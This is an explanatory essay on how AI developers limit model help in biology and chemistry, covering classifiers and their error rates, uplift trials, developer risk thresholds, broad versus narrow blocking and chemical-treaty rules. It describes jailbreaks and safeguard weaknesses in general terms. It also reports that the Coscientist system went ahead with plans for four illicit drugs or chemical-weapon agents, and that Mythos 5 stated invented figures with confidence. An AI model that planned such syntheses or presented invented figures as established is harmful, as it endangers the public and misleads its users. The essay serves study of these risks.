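# Safeguards against misuse and the deployment of AI in biology and chemistry

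## The deployment decision and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that develop large AI models limit what the models will do in biology and chemistry, because the knowledge that helps a scientist make a drug or a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. The models have become good at supplying this knowledge. They can write experimental protocols, troubleshoot laboratory procedures and design molecules and proteins, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert advisers. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to decline requests, filtering questions and answers, restricting who has access, or monitoring how people use the system. Before each release, a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are reliable enough. Outsiders who judge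 that decision usually know less than the developer, because a full description of the safeguards would also help an attacker.

### Dual use and uplift

Some research in biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for beneficial or harmful ends. For example, a live vaccine contains a weakened form of a pathogen, so scientists must grow the pathogen to make the vaccine. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why it restricts a good deal of legitimate biology on its Claude models.

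Developers can seldom tell the purpose of a request from its wording. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same organism in nearly the same words, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A developer that blocks only openly malicious requests will therefore miss the attackers who matter most. It could block everything an attacker might ask, but that would block the vaccine researcher too.

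Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources open to them, such as the internet. It is the relevant quantity in deciding whether to restrict a model, because dual-use knowledge is already available in university libraries and is not by itself a reason for restriction. Researchers can measure uplift in trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. Bengio and colleagues point out that a novice can find and make sense of relevant material faster with a model than with internet searches alone. A person who saves months of work this way has gained uplift even if every fact was public. But a model that only repeats the first page of search results provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

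### Classifiers and their errors

To restrict some kinds of help, a developer must be able to recognise requests for it. Most rely in part on a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The developer can then have the system refuse or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic chose a fallback for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models of 2026. When the biology classifier flags something, an older and weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead.

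Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives figures for a monitor that separated restricted biology from other biology. The monitor missed about 16 per cent of the restricted material in a test set, and about 35 per cent of what it flagged was not restricted. These are not the error rates of the whole product, because OpenAI had filled the test set with hard cases, including some that had fooled an earlier version, and the monitor was only one layer of several. OpenAI said that it had tuned its system to catch as much as possible and had accepted more false positives as a result.

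Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless even when both its error rates are low. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, which means that more than 99 per cent of the flagged requests will be harmless.

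A single score for "safety" can mislead. A model that refused every question about biology would have no false negatives, because it would never answer a hazardous prompt, but it would also have no scientific use. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests AI models on its BioTIER benchmark, which gives separate scores for the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign prompts that it answers (SecureBio, *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026).

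Some false negatives are accidents, and others result from a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is one attack strategy that works across many restricted questions, and developers fear it more than a trick that yields a single answer. OpenAI's threat modelling, carried out with outside biosecurity experts, indicated that an attacker would have to return to the model persistently over weeks or months to cause severe harm. A universal jailbreak gives such an attacker something close to an unrestricted model, whereas having to find a new trick for each question slows the attacker down and gives the developer another chance to notice each attempt.

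### Three kinds of attacker

A novice has little or no laboratory training. A trained scientist has the skills and perhaps a place to work, but lacks a particular piece of knowledge or wants to work faster. A state programme has staff, money, facilities and time. RAND, an American policy research organisation, used six attacker profiles in an August 2026 report that ScholarPeer summarised in *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The three above are enough to show why a limit that stops one attacker may do nothing to stop another.

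A novice needs help with nearly everything, so a filter that removes detailed practical guidance removes most of what the model could offer. A novice would also struggle to disguise a question as professional work or to notice a wrong answer. A trained scientist needs far less help and may only have to ask a few narrow questions. Honest scientists ask similar questions every day, so a filter strict enough to stop the misuse would stop them as well. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version of ChatGPT Agent and thought it could give the most help to people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought an inexperienced user would still lack practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These are opinions based on brief use of a 2025 model, and Bengio and colleagues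 say it is still debated whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state can employ its own specialists, and it may be able to build its own model or steal one. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts found that a state programme mostly cannot be blocked and has to be deterred, whereas cutting off information and materials may well stop a lone attacker. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Calling a safeguard reliable is therefore not very informative without specifying the attacker.

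### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic announced on May 22, 2025, that it had activated heightened safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Claude Opus 4 was the first model to carry them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides them into deployment measures, which make the model harder to misuse, and security measures, which make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numerical parameters that produce the model's behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters.

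Anthropic designed the deployment measures narrowly, to prevent extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what people could already do without language models. It did not aim to stop every jailbreak or withhold single facts that anyone can look up. It designed the standard to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, so state programmes were largely outside its scope.

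OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, "High" applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was so capable. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and it argued that adopting them early would let it test and refine them before they became necessary. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could meaningfully help novices. It argued that earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor gains can carry a model across it without any single release standing out.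 *Risky Business*, an assessment by the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised OpenAI for acting without definitive proof.

These decisions are weak evidence of danger, though, because a developer takes a precaution when its evidence is unsettled. In an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) recorded significant debate over whether the models available then would substantially help realistic attackers. Anthropic has since used firmer language, writing in August 2026 that its own assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

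### What a developer can do with a capable model

The most cautious option is to withhold the model. This prevents outside users from misusing it, although a thief still might, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from benefiting. Those who lose access include many people who do not work in biology. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months for all users, including programmers.

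Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits that at first blocked almost all biology requests. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut by about 85 per cent the number of biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead. This mostly helped people with health and educational questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

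A developer can also release a model with tighter limits for the public and looser ones for vetted users, which is known as trusted access. OpenAI did this with GPT-Rosalind-6, which it launched on October 30, 2026, for approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, with no additional training. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

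A developer releases a model with particular limits to particular users, and a judgement about one combination may not carry over to another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model in several configurations. On one set of requests that the model should decline, an early version with its outer classifiers switched off rarely refused, while the versions with full safeguards refused every time. OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the outer classifiers.

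The remaining option is to publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone, including researchers, can then study and adapt it without permission, and the developer cannot take the release back. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove many safeguards from open-weight models, so safeguards that work well on a company's own servers may not work once the weights are published.

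### The claim and the objections to it

The case for releasing a capable model with limits, whether to everyone or in tiers, depends on the claim that people can safely use capable models in biology and chemistry if limits on harmful outputs are reliable. Someone can accept this claim and still doubt that any existing limits are reliable. The failure of a limit also does not prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that gives attackers no uplift would be safe in this respect even without limits. "Safely" has to mean that the remaining risk is small enough to accept for the sake of the benefits, since even laboratories and chemical suppliers cannot eliminate all risk. People who agree on every test result may still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

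There are five main objections:

- The limits are unnecessary, because models add little to what a novice can do at the bench; in support, critics can cite an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, which found that language models often gave participants in a 2025 laboratory trial incorrect advice.
- The limits cannot hold, because attackers can keep trying and need only one method that works.
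- They cost science too much, because false positives fall on the people who are developing vaccines and drugs.
- Vetted users can also do harm, since genuine credentials and a genuine laboratory are no proof of good intentions.
- Attackers can go elsewhere, to an open-weight model, a specialised biological tool or a less careful company.

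## Estimating how much an unrestricted model would help an attacker

To decide whether a model needs limits, a developer has to estimate what an attacker could do with an unrestricted version. Researchers estimate this indirectly, because measuring it directly would mean giving the model to people who are trying to make a weapon. They use three methods. A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that the model answers by itself. In a planning or computer-based trial, people write plans or solve problems at a desk, some with a model and some with only the internet. In a laboratory trial, both groups do the physical lab work. Laboratory trials come closest to an attacker's task, but they take months, and companies have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

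Safeguards interfere with all these measurements. When a model refuses to answer, the tester learns about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them. The most informative studies therefore use versions with the safeguards removed.

### Knowledge benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used benchmark from SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions from their own specialties.

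A very low score on such a test would be reassuring, because the model could not give an attacker answers it does not have. A high score is harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice that an answer is wrong, and still has to carry out the instructions.

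Scores also fall when the questions look more like real work. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder version of an earlier biology benchmark, in which models write their own answers and often have to find a source or work from a file. Accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could make the same 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. Laboratory scientists make such changes routinely, but Claude Opus 5 scored only 59.2 per cent and the other models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent.

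### Trials at a computer

Studies with human users test whether people can get the knowledge out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some worked with several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

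Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a little more than tripling it. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate is a ratio of odds (right answers to wrong ones), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores existed. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

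The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On one general biology benchmark, the models alone averaged about 60 per cent, against 42 per cent for novices with access to them. The novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could, so the measured uplift could grow as people become more practised, even if the models stay the same.

Almost 90 per cent of the assisted participants did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the written responses of people answering test questions, and it concerns the models of mid-2025.

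Planning trials use a task closer to what an attacker would do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had Claude with its safeguards removed, and a control group had only basic internet resources. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Other researchers ran a similar experiment in 2023 and found no significant difference, which Anthropic attributes to the weaker models of the time.

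Developers can run large planning trials before releasing a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one with a pre-release model and 527 usable "red teams" of non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But participants in these trials don't carry out their plans. Graders have to judge from the written plan whether a step would work, and they can give marks for one that would fail in the lab.

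### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hands-on studies are rare, and most have had ten participants or fewer. In 2024 Anthropic ran one with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, though the protocols were fairly basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

The largest trial so far, run by Hong and colleagues with the non-profit Active Site, took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. They randomly divided 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, into a group with only the internet and a group that also had the leading models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a harmless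 virus that gene therapists use as a carrier. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is well within what chance would produce, so this is a null result.

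Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial's result to be evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and a survey of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With success as rare as it was, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

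The partial results lean towards a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without completed the step. After seeing the data, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than one registered in advance, but the upper end of its range makes a tenfold benefit for novices with these models very unlikely.

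Models that outscore virologists helped so little partly because they were often wrong. In the DNA assembly task, participants with models placed their first orders for materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and, according to Homeland Security News Wire, inferred that tacit knowledge (skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy) was not the only barrier. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can give users hands-on skill.

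The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so their trial left out some of the difficulties an attacker would face. They also warn against treating their figures as a worst case for the most capable models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a larger, fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

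### Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5

The most detailed developer assessment of 2026 is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. The two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
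- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes it. It would apply the label unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The CB-1 finding is therefore not proof that a novice with Mythos 5 could succeed.

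On CB-2 it concluded that Mythos 5 falls short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence that the model had reached the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The scores suggest that specialist training mattered little once everyone had Mythos 5, though there were only six teams. No team worked without the model, so the saving in time depends entirely on the graders' estimate.

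Mythos 5 also did well on computational tasks built from unpublished data, which it could not have memorised. In one, it predicted how well RNA sequences would perform on an undisclosed measure, and its average score was higher than those of 90 per cent of the 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

The trials with attack scenarios had more mixed results. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, although the control group was very small. Expert testers rated the model's help in chemistry at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating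 in biology. They also found arithmetic mistakes and unreliable molecular notation. The model's answers were worded with the same confidence whether the figures in them had been looked up or invented.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and because its judgement was so poor that it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because, in its experience, models do worse in real settings than on well-defined tasks. The company could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

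A model that falls short of CB-2 can still be dangerous. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve its chances. It rates the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. Anthropic was judging its own model, but a panel from the consultancy Deloitte tested it separately and reached findings consistent with those of the other expert testers.

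### Novices with older models and experts with newer ones

Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit, while Anthropic reports that its model can significantly help well-resourced attackers. These findings are compatible because they concern different people, tasks and models.

The user's expertise probably matters a great deal. When a model gives a plausible but wrong answer, a novice may lose a week to it, while a trained scientist may see the mistake at once and ask again. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ so much from reports of AI speeding up professional research. Anthropic's chemistry testers also found that more expert users got more out of the model. Some of the errors that its biology testers found in Mythos 5's output would have been catastrophic for a project if left unchecked, but an expert team would check them.

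The models are also about a year apart, but progress between generations cannot be the whole explanation. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study improved a great deal using models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The work in the two studies was different. Models help most with answering questions and designing things at a computer, and this may be the help that a team lacks if it already has a laboratory and people who can use it.

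Some of that computer work involves specialised biological software, which used to require separate training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models, working as agents that take actions on a computer, could choose and run such software. Many scored at or near 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but did worse when they had to match a tool to a realistic scenario. They could run the two tools in the study, though seldom with perfect consistency. This help reduces the expertise a user needs for the computer work but does not change the laboratory work.

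No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one that tested trained scientists with models of any generation. A developer releasing a model today therefore cannot cite the 2025 result as proof that novices would gain nothing from it. Mythos 5's performance on paper also does not show that it would get a novice through a procedure that more than nine in ten participants failed to complete in 2025.

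### Public information and hands-on skill

Critics who think the limits are unnecessary make two arguments. The first is that the models only repeat what is already public. Developers made a similar argument in April 2026, after biosecurity experts told the New York Times about disturbing answers from several chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

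Public information still has to be found, understood and put together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and trying, probably without success, to find the pieces oneself. The study by Zhang and colleagues supports him. Its control group could use the whole public internet and answered about 5 per cent of the problems correctly. If public availability were all that mattered, the group with a model would have scored about the same.

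The groups scored about the same on one of the eight task sets, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed the advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. The result is unreliable, since some models refused to answer and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. But if they are right, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from help with finding the right source and recognizing it as the right one. People who argue that the information is already public treat both steps as trivial.

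The argument from hands-on skill is stronger. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that an attacker cannot simply put genetic material into cells and expect a working virus. Nobody can learn how to rescue a failed experiment from a textbook alone. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that many difficult steps must all succeed. If there are seven steps and each has an even chance of success, all seven will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. She thinks that AI substantially helps with only one of the difficult steps and that the rest are physical work.

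How reassuring this is depends on how many steps a model improves. The central estimate from the laboratory trial is that a model makes a step 1.42 times as likely to succeed. If it does this for one of Olvera's seven steps, the chance of completing them all rises from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. If it does so for all seven, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. The step-by-step results of Hong and colleagues are weak evidence that a small benefit is spread across many steps, but their range of estimates includes no benefit. The calculation also assumes a single attempt, but a patient attacker may make several.

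Hands-on skill may also be a less uniform barrier than the argument implies. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected. The 2025 evidence supports the view that practical difficulty stops most novices, but it gives less support to the idea that no one can learn such skills without a teacher.

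The argument largely fails for a trained scientist, who already has the skill it relies on. In an invented example, a scientist has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of six steps and a 10 per cent chance at a seventh, which lies outside their field. The whole sequence then succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. If a model raises the chance at the weak step to 50 per cent, the total rises to about 27 per cent. The same help would raise the total from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent for a novice with an even chance at each of the other six steps. People with both the skill and the wish to cause mass harm are rare, but a model that does little for most novices could still make a large difference to someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge.

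## Deciding which biology and chemistry requests to block

A developer that decides to limit a model has to write down which requests the limits cover. Most of the later safeguards depend on this written policy. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used one set of categories to train the model, build the filters around it and find accounts for human review. If the policy leaves out a kind of harmful request, even a filter that follows the policy perfectly will let those requests through.

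### Sorting requests into categories

OpenAI first developed attack scenarios with biosecurity experts and broke them down into steps. It called a step critical if failing at it would badly delay or deter an attacker, several types of attacker would commonly need it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. Steps that some attackers could skip were classed as semi-critical. This focuses the limits on the steps where withholding help would make the most difference.

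The resulting policy has three main categories. "Biological weaponization" is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as help evading suppliers' checks on DNA orders. "High-risk dual use" is any help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user is developing a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do an experiment or acquire materials.

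The two dual-use categories differ mainly in how practical the help is, so a system can answer part of a question. According to BGR, ChatGPT does not give actionable steps for dual-use requests on topics such as virology experiments. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the aim as withholding enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. This is a sensible way to limit novices, who need the steps, but it does less to limit trained scientists, who may be able to work them out from a good general explanation.

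Anthropic sorts biology requests for Claude Fable 5 into four groups. The table shows how the system has treated each group since the August 2026 update.

| Group | Typical content | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Requests that plainly serve to cause harm | A weaker model takes over |
| Dual-use | Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design | A weaker model takes over |
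| Very likely harmless | Requests that the classifier cannot confidently tell apart from dual-use work | A weaker model takes over, as a precaution |
| Clearly harmless | Everyday health questions and biology for students | Fable 5 answers |

The "very likely harmless" group is the safety margin. Anthropic would like to answer these requests, but blocks them because its classifier is imprecise near the line. In an invented example, a classifier receives 100 dual-use requests and 10,000 harmless ones. With a small margin, it misses 10 dual-use requests and wrongly blocks 100 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it misses one and wrongly blocks 1,500. Whether catching nine more dual-use requests justifies blocking 1,400 more harmless ones depends on how much damage the nine could do.

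The margin and the policy can change separately. The August update shrank the margin but still blocked dual-use work. Improving the classifier would not resolve whether to block a vaccine developer's question, because that is a policy decision.

The hardest decisions concern dual-use work, and Anthropic explains its reasoning in most detail for cybersecurity, where it uses a similar set of four categories. There, it prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use activities are part of many professionals' daily work, and legitimate cases differ from harmful ones only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Anthropic blocks these activities too, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin.

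### Narrow and broad lines

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections of 2025 narrowly targeted extended help for people with a basic technical education. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company committed to identifying the most likely ways such people could obtain or use a weapon with a model's help, and to putting significant obstacles in their way.

Blocking only a narrow range of requests allows most professional science, but Anthropic acknowledged that this gave weaker protection where a small amount of guidance would be enough, and against routes to a weapon other than those it had focused on. Anthropic also could not rule out that a novice might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without the model. It provisionally set such cases aside because it thought a person with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice.

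A trained scientist who lacks one piece of knowledge may need only a little guidance. OpenAI therefore added safeguards against misuse by experts before it launched ChatGPT Agent, even though its formal threshold concerned novices. Its own experts had identified a danger that the model would directly help other experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. OpenAI did not extend the threat model to entirely new weapons.

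Fable 5 blocks whole fields of professional work. Its classifier therefore mostly has to recognise a field, which is easier than recognising a dangerous project within it. An attacker who presents a project as ordinary virology gains little, because the system blocks ordinary virology too. The disadvantage is that this also blocks virologists doing legitimate work.

A restriction that affects a small share of all queries may still cover most of what full-time pathogen researchers want from a model. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) considers a deliberately crude system that requires proof of identity or qualifications for every question related to pathogens. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, he estimates that this would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, which include those researchers' questions. He compares this with an existing set of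 classifiers that wrongly refused about 0.5 per cent. His estimate leaves out the toxicology and molecular design that Fable 5's line also covers.

The broad line was still in place in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again differ only in their safeguards, and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Anthropic reports Mythos results where Fable's safeguards intervene, and its results table gives only a Mythos 5.2 score for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common task in drug development. The public version, Fable 5.2, therefore still could not do this kind of work freely.

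Whether to block a narrow or broad range of requests depends on who would gain most from the model. If novices are the main danger, blocking a narrow range stops most of the help they need without affecting most scientists. However, the evidence on Mythos 5 suggests that skilled teams now gain more than novices do, and narrow blocking works poorly against such teams. Broad blocking is easier to justify for a model like this, at least while the developer has no better way to tell scientists from attackers.

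Which requests a developer should block can change even if its model doesn't, because uplift depends on what else is available. In cybersecurity, Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and is more willing to let it find the rest. A developer that applied this rule to biology would loosen its limits whenever another company released a capable model with weak safeguards. That would be reasonable for each developer separately, since its own restriction would no longer achieve much. But if every developer followed the rule, they would all loosen their limits to match the least careful company.

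### Chemistry and the rule of purpose

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in both biology and chemistry, but the categories described above are biological. The high-risk category concerns self-replicating agents, and toxic chemicals do not replicate. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty that came into force in 1997, defines a chemical weapon in detail.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient used to make one), counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Without it, a ban on chlorine would be unworkable because waterworks use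 it to disinfect drinking water, but an exemption would be dangerous because armies have used it to kill people.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. An unlisted chemical such as chlorine still counts as a chemical weapon under the treaty if someone intends to use it as one. Wybitul points out that the schedules include precursors as well as finished weapons. He takes this as evidence that experts can sometimes break a dangerous project into components and control each one.

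A filter can apply the schedules fairly easily, but it cannot directly apply the general purpose criterion because it has only the user's messages. Inspectors can visit a factory and compare its stocks with its declared business. Company rules do not remove this difficulty. Anthropic's usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), forbids using the company's models to develop chemical weapons or their precursors, or to get around the legal controls on acquiring them. But many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so whoever enforces the rule still has to judge what a particular user wants them for.

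*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration that drew wide attention to the problem. A small American company had a model that proposed new drug molecules and avoided those it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, the researchers had the model look for toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that met their chosen score, including some known chemical warfare agents and many molecules that appeared to be new.

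The researchers made none of these molecules, and their predicted toxicity may be wrong, so the demonstration did not show that anyone could produce a new weapon this way. It did show that predicting toxicity, which drug developers need to do to keep medicines safe, could also help someone looking for a poison. It also showed that relying on lists has a weakness, since a molecule that nobody has made before will not be on one.

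Chemists soon connected language models to laboratory tools, and the early systems included some hazard checks. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent Autonomous Scientific Research Capabilities of Large Language Models*, introduced the system later named Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan experiments and run them on laboratory equipment. They asked it to make 11 illicit drugs or chemical weapons agents. It went ahead with a plan for four and refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the internet, which suggests that it often had to look a substance up before treating it as dangerous.

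ChemCrow, which Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) presented in *Augmenting Large Language Models with Chemistry Tools*, had a more systematic check. Before planning how to make a substance, the system compared it with published lists of chemical weapons and precursors and stopped if it found a match. Anyone can inspect such a check, and it rarely blocks legitimate work. But it applies only the treaty's schedules, so it offers little protection against the misuse of unlisted chemicals.

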